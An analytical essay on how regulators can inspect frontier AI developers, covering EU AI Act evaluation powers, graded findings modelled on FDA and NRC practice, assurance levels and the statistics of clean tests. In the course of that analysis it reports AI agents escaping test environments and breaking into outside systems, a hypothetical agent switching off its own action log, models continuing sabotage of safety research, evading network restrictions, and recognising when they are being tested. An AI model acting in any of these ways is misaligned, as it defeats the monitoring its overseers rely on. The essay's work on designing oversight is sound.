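The widest category in the regulation is access at the level of the developer's own employees. When the Commission published its draft in March, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard would vary from company to company (PPC Land, 2026). The objection has some merit, since a developer that gave its staff little access would have to give the regulator little too. The association wanted the rule to require only access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text keeps employee-level access, allows access beyond it, and requires whatever the Commission requests to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".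 This gives the association part of the limit it wanted without letting a company's internal policy restrict what the Commission can request.

| Type of access | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and written answers | Conduct; the rules and records for internal deployment | Whether the set is complete; capability and disposition |
| Interviews | Conduct; how staff use models internally | Whether what staff believe about the model is true |
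| API to the product | Safeguards against misuse; capability, if a test succeeds | Capability, if tests fail; theft protection; disposition; internal deployment |
| Version without safeguards | Capability | Whether the safeguards work; disposition |
| Weights and system state | Capability, with more confidence; disposition, indirectly | Conduct; how the company uses and protects the model |
| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Safeguards, including theft protection; internal deployment | Capability and disposition |
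| Employee-level access | Internal deployment of the model under evaluation; parts of the other four | Disposition, beyond indirect evidence; other models |

How much an inspector learns also depends on how fast the connection is and how long access lasts. A test that needs 100,000 answers takes a week if the developer's connection delivers ten a minute, so the Commission may set minimum requirements for performance and capacity. It has not set a minimum length for an evaluation. Uuk asked for longer periods for models with systemic risk, arguing that evaluators widely find that thoroughness depends on how long they have access.

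The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do. A developer who can read the inspectors' questions can work out what they suspect and adjust the model or its filters. With logging off, the developer knows that a test is coming but need not know what it contains. The draft would have let the Commission order a developer to "disable and remove" such logging, but the final text covers only disabling it.

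Switching off logs creates a risk that Uuk's comments do not address, because developers use logs to notice when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) does something it should not. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told the scientific panel on October 9 about agents that had escaped control. She mentioned incidents at four developers and at independent organisations that evaluate models. An inspector who tests a dangerous model with the developer's logging off needs an equally good monitor of their own. The regulation allows logging to be switched off only as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require, but it does not require a replacement.

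Outside experts may run the tests on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can pick them from a standing list or from the scientific panel, and must consider their ties to any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk complained that the draft did not make experts declare their interests, and the final version requires this. It also lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

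### Findings and the developer's reply

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. The Commission's *Article 93* page says it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

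Before deciding on a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It receives every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts the developer names may read the rest of the evidence in full, with rare exceptions, but may not share it with the company. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a rule that also gives AI developers the procedural rights companies have under EU product law, including a chance to be heard before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

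In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. This power comes close to a drug regulator's veto over new drugs, but it applies only when officials already suspect a breach. Uuk objected that the draft allowed these measures only before proceedings open, which makes little sense if the danger becomes clear halfway through a long investigation. The final text keeps that limit.

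The regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. Uuk had proposed publishing a redacted summary. Without one, customers, rival researchers and the European Parliament may never learn that an inspection took place, or how good it was. In Illinois, by contrast, the public gets a redacted audit report, but the state cannot read the redacted parts.

### What the Commission has used since August

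The Commission's powers began on August 2. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, each titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that more than 30 companies received requests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that around 10 companies were asked about safety and around 20 about copyright, and that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work because, she said, models are now so advanced that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time.

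The questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor a model after release. In early November the AI Office was still analysing the companies' answers. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

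All of these steps fall under Article 91. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody has yet seen how employee-level access or the switched-off logs would work. The slow start makes legal sense, since insufficient answers are one of the two grounds for testing a model. But the Commission could use the other ground, systemic risk, without waiting, and some campaigners think it should be ready to. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

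### Models used only inside the company

The EU has the least power over models that developers have not released. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, no product offered to others depends on those processes, and nobody's rights are affected.

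The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and legal specialists doubt that the Act covers such a case. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, inspectors could check a developer's claim that its containment works only after the containment had failed, although this is the claim they would most like to check beforehand. A court may reject the official's reading.

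Employee-level access does not close this gap, because the Commission may request access to the model it is evaluating, and a more capable unreleased model on the same company's computers is a separate model. An EU evaluation of a product already on sale would not automatically have covered the unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration.

California uses reporting requirements to cover developers' internal use of their models. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. This informs the state about internal models before a release or an accident, but the summaries report the developer's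 own conclusions, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check them.

The federal FRONTIER Act would combine this early start with an outside check. Its duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending, so an IVO should not need to wait for a product release. The audits of recursive self-improvement in Rep. Trahan's rewrite would reach furthest inside a company, because self-improvement work is done almost entirely with models on the company's own computers. The bill would be the strongest of the three on internal deployment, but Congress has not passed it.

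### Models that change and records the developer chooses

An inspection describes a model as it was on particular dates. Afterwards the developer may retrain it, give it new tools or loosen a filter. To detect a swap, an inspector can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the servers. But Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. A fingerprint of the weights alone would not distinguish those two products, so the inspector would also have to fingerprint the filters and settings. Developers often make harmless changes, and an inspector can't tell from a new fingerprint whether a change matters.

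The EU regulation partly addresses this in two ways. The Commission can arrange to receive information through an API in real or near real time, which could alert it to a new version. It can also reopen a closed case if the systemic risk from a model changes significantly, though somebody still has to notice the change.

Records raise a harder problem, because the developer knows what exists and the inspector has to ask for it. Fines for incomplete answers discourage a company from leaving things out on purpose, but they don't help with events the company itself has missed. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

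Random sampling should keep a developer from choosing which records inspectors see, but it could miss rare incidents. It was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, where violations were common. AI incidents can be far rarer. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

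If each of the three incidents occurred in a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 of the 140,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. A 95% chance would have required reading about 88,000 runs. It is better to search the whole collection for a sign of trouble, such as any connection to an outside address, and to read closely only the runs that match. This requires logs that captured the sign and access to the complete records on the developer's own systems, rather than a folder of documents the company has prepared.

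### Evaluators who stay, and inspections of the whole lab

A permanent presence would reduce all three problems. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company over a long period. Someone who is there every week can learn of an internal model before its release, notice when a new version replaces the one they tested, and ask for a record because a colleague mentioned it. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to this, but its access was restricted and Anthropic had the right to redact the results.

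Those limits exist because the arrangement is voluntary. A company can narrow or end an embedded evaluator's access when the findings become awkward, and it faces no fine for breaking its promise of access. For embedding to work as inspection, the evaluator would need a protected term, the right to report to a regulator without the company's consent, and a list of systems the company may not close to them.

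Inspectors who share an office with the people they inspect may come to adopt their outlook. For this reason, American nuclear regulators move resident inspectors to a different reactor site after at most seven years. The risk may be greater in AI, because the developer is also the inspector's obvious next employer. Rotating inspectors would help, but each new inspector needs weeks to learn how the company works and becomes one more person who knows its secrets.

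Under the proposal for "whole-lab inspections", inspectors would examine the company as a whole instead of one model. The main advantage is that they could ask about a model without already knowing its name. One way to find undeclared models is to add up the computing that the developer's chips could have done over a period, subtract the training runs, experiments and customer traffic that the developer has declared, and ask about the rest.

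A rough example suggests that such an inspection would be much better at finding a secret new model than a secret change to a known one. If a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, would occupy all of them for about 29 days. The developer would find it hard to explain a gap of that size in the accounts. But retraining an existing model with a hundredth as many operations would take about seven hours, which the developer could hide among ordinary experiments.

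An inspector with access to the whole company can also compare claims that separate inspections would examine one at a time. If the safety team reports that monitoring covers all internal use, for example, the inspector can check this against the infrastructure team's records. But METR needed those 11 weeks for a single question, so a review of the whole company in a similar time could easily be superficial.

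### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reason to resist some of this, because an inspector who knows how a company trains its models could pass that on to a rival, even by accident. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report because of this concern. In the EU, a developer can't withhold a document from the Commission on the ground that it is secret, but the Commission must not disclose business secrets and binds its experts to the same confidentiality. The Commission may require the developer to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to describe what each redaction covers. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something over the developer's objection, it must give reasons and wait at least a week.

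This is a better rule than letting the developer redact alone, because an official can compare the blacked-out passage with the reason given for it. It still depends on officials who can tell a training secret from information that would only embarrass the developer. The developer can also object to an expert who lacks the required independence or competence. AI & Partners complained that the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply, and the final regulation adds none. A company can ask for more time or go to the EU's courts, but going to court does not by itself suspend the order.

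Security is the more serious objection because stolen weights give the thief the model, whereas a leaked document does limited harm. Every additional copy is another target. The Commission must review an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and the expert must maintain those arrangements throughout. The regulation neither forbids nor requires moving weights off the developer's premises. Access to the hosting infrastructure lets inspectors work on the developer's machines without making another copy. The inspectors then depend on equipment the developer controls, so they would want to check the fingerprint of the model they are testing and keep their own record of the results.

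The EU added 38 people to the AI Office for enforcement, Financial Express reports. That is fewer than four new people for each of the 10 or so companies that received safety questions, and the same office also handles copyright. Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The EU rules also reduce the inspectors' computing burden by requiring the developer to provide a working connection to the model at whatever speed the Commission's decision specifies. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR computing credits voluntarily.

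## How inspection findings are graded

Even an inspector with full access will find faults that vary widely in severity. Suppose the law allows only a pass or a fail, and a developer that fails must take its model off the market. If the developer files one test report a week late, the inspector will probably pass it because a ban would be absurd, and the record won't show the late report. A stricter inspector would ban the model over paperwork, and the developer would learn to hide the next late report. A graded outcome places the result on a scale of several steps, each with its own consequence, so the inspector can record a small fault as small and ask for a small repair.

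### Three classes for a factory

The FDA inspects the factories that make medicines, food and medical devices, and gives each inspection one of three classes. Under the FDA's *Inspection classifications*, "no action indicated" means the investigator found no objectionable conditions. "Voluntary action indicated" means the investigator found objectionable conditions, but the agency is not prepared to take or recommend regulatory action over them. "Official action indicated" means the agency recommends regulatory action.

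Rogers, writing as the FDA's associate commissioner for regulatory affairs, describes the steps of an inspection in *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification*. The investigator hands over a notice of inspection, examines the factory and its records, and talks to employees. At the end, the investigator discusses any concerns with the managers and may give them a written list of observations. These are possible violations, not the agency's final view. The investigator then writes a detailed report with the supporting evidence.

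The investigator recommends a class, but the agency decides it after weighing the report, the company's reply to the observations, and any corrections the company has made or proposed. The company can therefore argue its case before the class becomes final, and may improve its grade by repairing the fault quickly. This speeds up repairs, but it also makes the class depend on both the state of the factory on the day of the visit and the quality of the company's response. An AI regulator that copied this rule would have to decide how much credit to give for a repair that nobody has checked yet.

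After a bad result, the FDA can return to see whether the company has made the corrections. If the company hasn't, or if the corrections don't work, the agency can seize products or seek a court injunction. The FDA publishes the final classes on a dashboard, with some exceptions.

The middle grade covers everything from a factory with one untidy logbook to a factory just short of official action, and the public sees the same label for both.

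### Colours for a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades each finding separately and then considers them together. Its *Reactor Oversight Process* grades findings in four colours, which the *Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines mainly by how much a fault raised the risk of damage to the reactor core. Inspectors grade the operator's mistake rather than the broken part. If a pump fails because the plant had no adequate maintenance procedure, the finding is the lack of that procedure.

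Green covers an increase of up to one in a million per year of operation. White runs from there to 10 in a million, Yellow to 100 in a million, and Red is anything higher. Minor faults get no colour. The colour depends on how long the fault lasted as well as how serious it was. For example, a hypothetical fault might add 100 in a million per year for as long as it persists. If the operator repairs it after two weeks, the fault has added about 4 in a million, which is White. If the repair takes six months, the fault has added about 50 in a million, which is Yellow.

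The inspector normally makes the first assessment. If the finding may be worse than Green, it goes to a panel of four NRC managers representing the office responsible for the inspection, the inspection programme, the technical specialists and the enforcement office. If the colour depends on a risk calculation, another analyst reviews the calculation first. According to NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the four managers must reach a consensus that all can at least generally accept. If the panel lacks the information to choose a colour, and a different assumption would move the finding across several colours, it labels the finding "greater than Green" and tells the operator what information would help to settle the matter.

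The operator has 10 days to say how it will respond and 40 days to make its case in writing or at a conference. An operator that declines both loses its right to appeal. The NRC aims to decide every final colour within 255 days of identifying the problem. That would be slow for AI, because the company could have replaced the model before the finding was graded.

The NRC uses the colours and performance data reported by operators to place each plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. It revised the criteria in May (NRC 2026).

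| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection; the operator makes its own repairs |
| 2 | Other White results | Extra inspection of the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow | Broader extra inspection; senior managers meet the NRC's regional head |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | In-depth inspection, including safety culture; a letter recording the operator's commitments; possible orders, up to a shutdown |
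| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

An operator can largely predict the response to a given set of colours. The NRC's staff can depart from the table in rare cases, but their most senior official must approve it, and the agency publishes the reasons. A plant in Column 4 stays there until it has met the commitments in its letter, even if it has no open findings left. The NRC also looks for patterns among small faults. If 20 findings in a year involve human performance, for example, it records a theme that it may raise with the operator before something worse happens.

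The May revision rewards operators for finding their own faults. Under the earlier rules, described in NRC (2017), any single White finding led to an extra inspection. Now the plant stays in Column 1 if the operator identified the White finding itself, although the operator must still analyse the cause and NRC inspectors review that analysis. An AI regime needs such a rule even more, because developers often know about faults that an inspector would struggle to find.

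None of the five columns contains a fine. The NRC has a separate enforcement process for violations that are wilful, obstruct the regulator or cause actual harm, because it considers the colours alone inadequate. This division is sensible because a false statement to an inspector may not change the risk of an accident, so it could be graded Green on a scale that measures only risk. The NRC still gives the fault behind the violation its own colour.

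The system has had some success in changing how companies behave. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a nonprofit that has long criticized safety at nuclear plants, describes a plant whose owner, the Arizona Public Service Company, first dismissed its worsening grades as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The extra inspections found more such occurrences, the plant dropped into worse columns, and the owner replaced its senior managers. This is only one case, and the owner acted after inspectors had been pressing it for some time. In the same study, which covers the system's first decade, the worst performer was a reactor at Oconee in South Carolina, which spent 67.5% of quarters outside the best column.

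Staff have also struggled to grade consistently. In 2016 the NRC's inspector general recommended clear and consistent expectations for the people who grade findings, and found that the agency did not know how much staff effort the process took (RadWaste Monitor, *OIG Offers NRC Improvements for Safety Inspections*, 2016).

A more serious failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the plant had only Green results in the first quarter of 2002, and the NRC thought it was the best performer in the Midwest. The plant shut down that same quarter, and workers found that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The Green results were accurate about the faults inspectors had found, but they didn't show how thoroughly anyone had looked at the lid.

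### How well the developer did and how sure the inspector is

A single grade can hide this difference, so an inspection regime needs two scales: a performance grade for how well the developer did and an assurance level for how sure the inspector is. The two vary independently. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An inspector who finds nothing wrong after a quick look would give a good performance grade with a low assurance level.

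Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed an early performance scale for AI, when only four companies had published a safety framework. Graders give a framework a letter from A to F on each of seven criteria:

- credibility, meaning how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it
- robustness, or whether it allows for uncertainty
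- feasibility of the commitments
- likely compliance with them
- empowerment of the staff who must carry them out
- transparency to outsiders
- external scrutiny

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. Under credibility, for example, graders check whether a clear causal path connects the company's tests and thresholds to lower risk. An A means any further improvement would be marginal. A C means the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes demand, and an F means almost every part needs work. Graders judge credibility on the evidence, not by comparison with rivals, so a framework that follows every current best practice could still get a low mark.

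Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to assign the letter grades. Outside researchers could grade the framework in a survey, or they could grade it, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then grade it again. An auditor could also grade it with access to confidential information and key staff. A D from a survey respondent who has read only the published document looks the same as a D from an auditor who has interviewed the safety team, though the auditor's deserves more trust. The rubric includes transparency and external scrutiny, but these criteria measure how easily outsiders can check the company, not how thoroughly a particular grader did so.

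Alaga and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the rubric. Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, adjacent grades may be difficult to tell apart, and all seven criteria count equally although they probably do not matter equally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) addressed the last problem by weighting its 65 criteria. It scored 12 companies' frameworks from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted each rival's best practices would have scored 54%, so the low scores did not simply reflect an impossible standard. The scores cover written commitments, which a company could break after scoring well.

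Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on how long the auditors stay, what they may see, and how much they rely on what the company tells them.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can test several versions of the model through an API and switch off its filters, but they largely accept the company's statements about itself without checking them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not undisclosed models or gaps between the company's documents and its practice. Brundage and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $300,000 to $600,000.

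AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. At this level, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still conceal a training run or commit a sophisticated fraud.

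AAL-3, high assurance, requires auditors to be present for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine anything. They follow training runs and major decisions as they happen, and somebody other than the company pays them. They should catch most concealment unless the company has compromised the monitoring.

AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to hold up even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, inspect computer chips for tampering and try to defeat their own checks. Brundage and colleagues intend it to match the level of proof that countries demand for an arms control treaty. Either of the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

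According to the January 2026 paper, only AAL-1 was achievable at the time. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's study at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and methods, but was much narrower.

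The four levels mostly measure protection against a careless or dishonest company, but an honest company can also be wrong about its own model. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues allow for unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. A single level for the whole audit would therefore overstate confidence in claims about the model's disposition, so it would be better to grade each finding separately.

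Illinois law has neither scale. The annual audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and evaluate whether it is in "substantial compliance" with the act, according to National Law Review, whose summary mentions no grades. A developer with one late document and a developer that barely meets the standard could both be in substantial compliance. The phrase also leaves open whether the developer's framework was good and whether the auditor read every log or a small sample. A careful auditor can explain all this in the report, but redactions may hide the explanation from the public, and an auditor hired by the developer has a reason to interpret "substantial" loosely.

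### Three findings at an invented developer

Suppose inspectors visit a frontier developer under a regime that uses both scales. For performance, they use the NRC's colours, but only to mean very low, low, moderate and high significance, because nobody can calculate an AI equivalent of core damage risk. For assurance, they rate each finding as limited, moderate or high.

The inspectors first find that the company released a small update four days before testing it for biological risks, although the company promises in its framework to run this test before every release. The update passed the test. Complete server logs confirm the dates.

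Next, an inspector logs in with an ordinary engineer's account and tries to copy a dummy file stored beside the weights of an unreleased model. The copy succeeds, and no alarm goes off.

The last finding concerns an AI agent that the company uses to write code. In 3 of 2,000 internal runs, the agent switched off a log of its actions. The company's engineers blame a software bug, but the inspectors cannot tell whether that was the cause or the agent was avoiding supervision.

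| Finding | Performance | Assurance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late biology test | White | High | The company explains the cause and changes its release procedure; inspectors check the change |
| Copyable weights | Red | High | An order to close the gap within days, a repeat of the test, and penalty proceedings |
| Agent switching off a log | Greater than Green, colour undecided | Limited | The company restricts the agent and hands over full records within 40 days; no penalty yet |

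The agent's case shows why the kind of consequence should depend on the level of assurance. Fining the company for what may be a bug would be unfair. But if inspectors had to be certain before acting at all, the company would gain from keeping them uncertain. A workable rule is to require high assurance for a penalty and only limited assurance for a temporary precaution.

The grade should also depend on the reason for the uncertainty. If the company refuses without good reason to hand over its records, the inspectors can assume the worse explanation. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences, which financial auditing standards already allow. If the company hands over everything and the model's motive is still unclear, a harsher grade would punish the company for the limits of the science. The precaution might then last a long time and restrict a harmless agent, so the law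 should specify who decides when it ends.

Averaging the grades would be a mistake. If the same inspection also produced 40 Green findings, the company's average would look excellent, even though a thief with one engineer's password could take its most capable model. In the NRC's table, one Red finding puts a plant in Column 4 no matter how many Green findings it has.

### Published grades

Alaga and colleagues hope that public grades will start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their frameworks to avoid embarrassment or to be seen as leaders. The best-known evidence comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne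 illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

The evidence that restaurant grades reduced illness in Los Angeles has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. Applying the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading produced similar "effects".

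Ho had already found problems with the grades themselves in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection, and officials had moved inspectors away from worse hazards to settle disputes over grades. Publishing grades makes every borderline case matter more, so businesses argue harder and inspectors have more reason to be generous.

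School inspections in England show the risk of publishing a single overall grade. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, used to grade each state school as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In 2023 a coroner concluded that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to the suicide of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. The government dropped the overall grade in September 2024, arguing that it gave parents little information and put schools under great pressure. Inspectors continued to grade separate areas such as behaviour and leadership, and Ofsted later introduced report cards with a five-step scale for each area.

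Public grades may also work less well for AI than for restaurants. A diner who sees a C can avoid the risk by eating elsewhere. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who don't use it, so the developer may not lose many customers over a bad grade. The grade would probably matter more to insurers, investors and legislators, who can read a longer report instead of a single letter.

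Some grades should not be public straight away. For security findings at nuclear plants, the NRC discloses only that a plant has at least one result worse than Green, and withholds the number and the colours. An AI regulator would need a similar exception. If it published the Red finding about copyable weights before the invented developer had fixed the problem, thieves would learn which company to attack.

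## What testing can show about behaviour nobody has observed

In the invented inspection, the agent switched off its log in 3 of 2,000 runs, which gave the inspectors a finding to grade. If it had never done so, the company could have claimed that its agents don't switch off their logs, and the inspectors would have had to decide how far to believe that. Full access would not settle the question, because the claim also covers runs that have not happened yet. Claims that a model has no hidden aims, or that it will behave well in situations nobody has tried, are difficult to check for the same reason.

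### How many clean tests a claim needs

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, inspectors rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out, called the 95% upper bound, therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 2,000 clean runs, the agent could still fail 0.15% of the time, or about once in 670 runs.

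To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, the inspectors would need about three million tests without a failure. The claim is modest, since a model that carried out ten million tasks a day at that rate would still fail ten times a day. But if each test took an hour and the inspectors ran 1,000 at once, testing would take 125 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the inspectors would then need 4.7 million tests.

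Real test programmes are much smaller. For its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour in a simulated scenario. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, the bound would be about one in 1,070. Even that bound assumes the sessions were independent, but they came from about 1,600 scenarios, each run twice. If both runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the true n would be 1,600 and the bound would double.

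The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model before release. In one test, the model started partway through a task in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research, and it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. With two failures in n samples, the upper bound on the true rate is about 6.3/n, which here is 0.4%. An earlier model, Mythos 5, continued 13.6% of the time. A test of this size can therefore show that one model behaves better than another, but not that a failure is extremely rare.

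The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores in its 3,200 sessions reflect its choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. It chose many of those scenarios to be difficult, which should make a clean result more reassuring. If the tests were 100 times as likely as ordinary use to trigger a failure, 30,000 clean tests would support the one-in-a-million claim. But nobody can measure that factor for a failure that has never been observed.

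Monitoring real use avoids this problem and supplies far more data. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, when used inside the company, occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a failure occurred in exactly 0.01% of responses, 3,200 independent tests would miss it about 73% of the time. Monitoring can catch such failures, but only after the model is in use and only if the monitor identifies them. That is acceptable for small failures, but the first observation would come too late if the failure could kill many people.

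### What one result is worth

An inspection can miss a false claim or wrongly flag a true one, so the value of its result depends on how often it makes each mistake and on what share of claims were false to begin with. In an example with invented percentages, 20% of 1,000 safety claims are false, and inspection catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Inspection finds nothing | Inspection flags the claim | Total |
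|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| True claims | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| All claims | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Share that are false | 9.5% | 75% | 20% |

A clean result lowers the chance that the claim is false from 20% to about 9.5%, and an adverse result raises it to 75%. Both results are useful evidence but not proof. If every adverse result led straight to a fine, one fine in four would be for a claim that was true.

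The results depend heavily on the share of claims assumed to be false at the start. If only 2% were false, the same inspection would flag 12 false claims and 49 true ones, so about four flags in five would be mistaken. If half were false, a claim that passed inspection would still have a 30% chance of being false. Two people who disagree about how often developers' claims are false can therefore draw different conclusions from the same inspection report without either making an error.

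A second inspection helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, which requires a test that misses different problems. Two clean results would then reduce the chance that the safety claim is false to about 4%.

### When the test changes the behaviour

This arithmetic assumes that the thing being tested behaves as it would if nobody were testing it. Volkswagen broke that assumption with software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, where the same cars emitted far more. Even if a laboratory had repeated the official test three million times and recorded three million passes, the 3/n bound would have applied only to cars under laboratory conditions.

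The distortion can also arise without secret software. The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air-quality sites measure fine particles only every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days around these sites. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap around six-day sites disappeared after their monitors closed.

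The gap rose above the average, to more than 7%, when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been clean. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. The readings were therefore least reliable in counties near the limit, where the regulator most needed them. Heavier penalties could likewise make AI inspections less reliable, because they give developers more reason to look good during a test.

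Zou could detect the gap only because a satellite passed over every day. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined more than 1,300 American monitors and found signs of a cruder tactic, in which officials strategically shut down clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

China reduced the opportunity for tampering by automating its air pollution monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of coarser particles rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. An AI regulator can copy part of this approach by running tests itself instead of accepting the developer's results. That prevents the developer from altering the score, but it does not help if the model recognises the test.

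### Models that recognise tests

Many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models do this, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. The highest overall score in a 2025 study that the paper builds on was 0.83, but the two studies used different material, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

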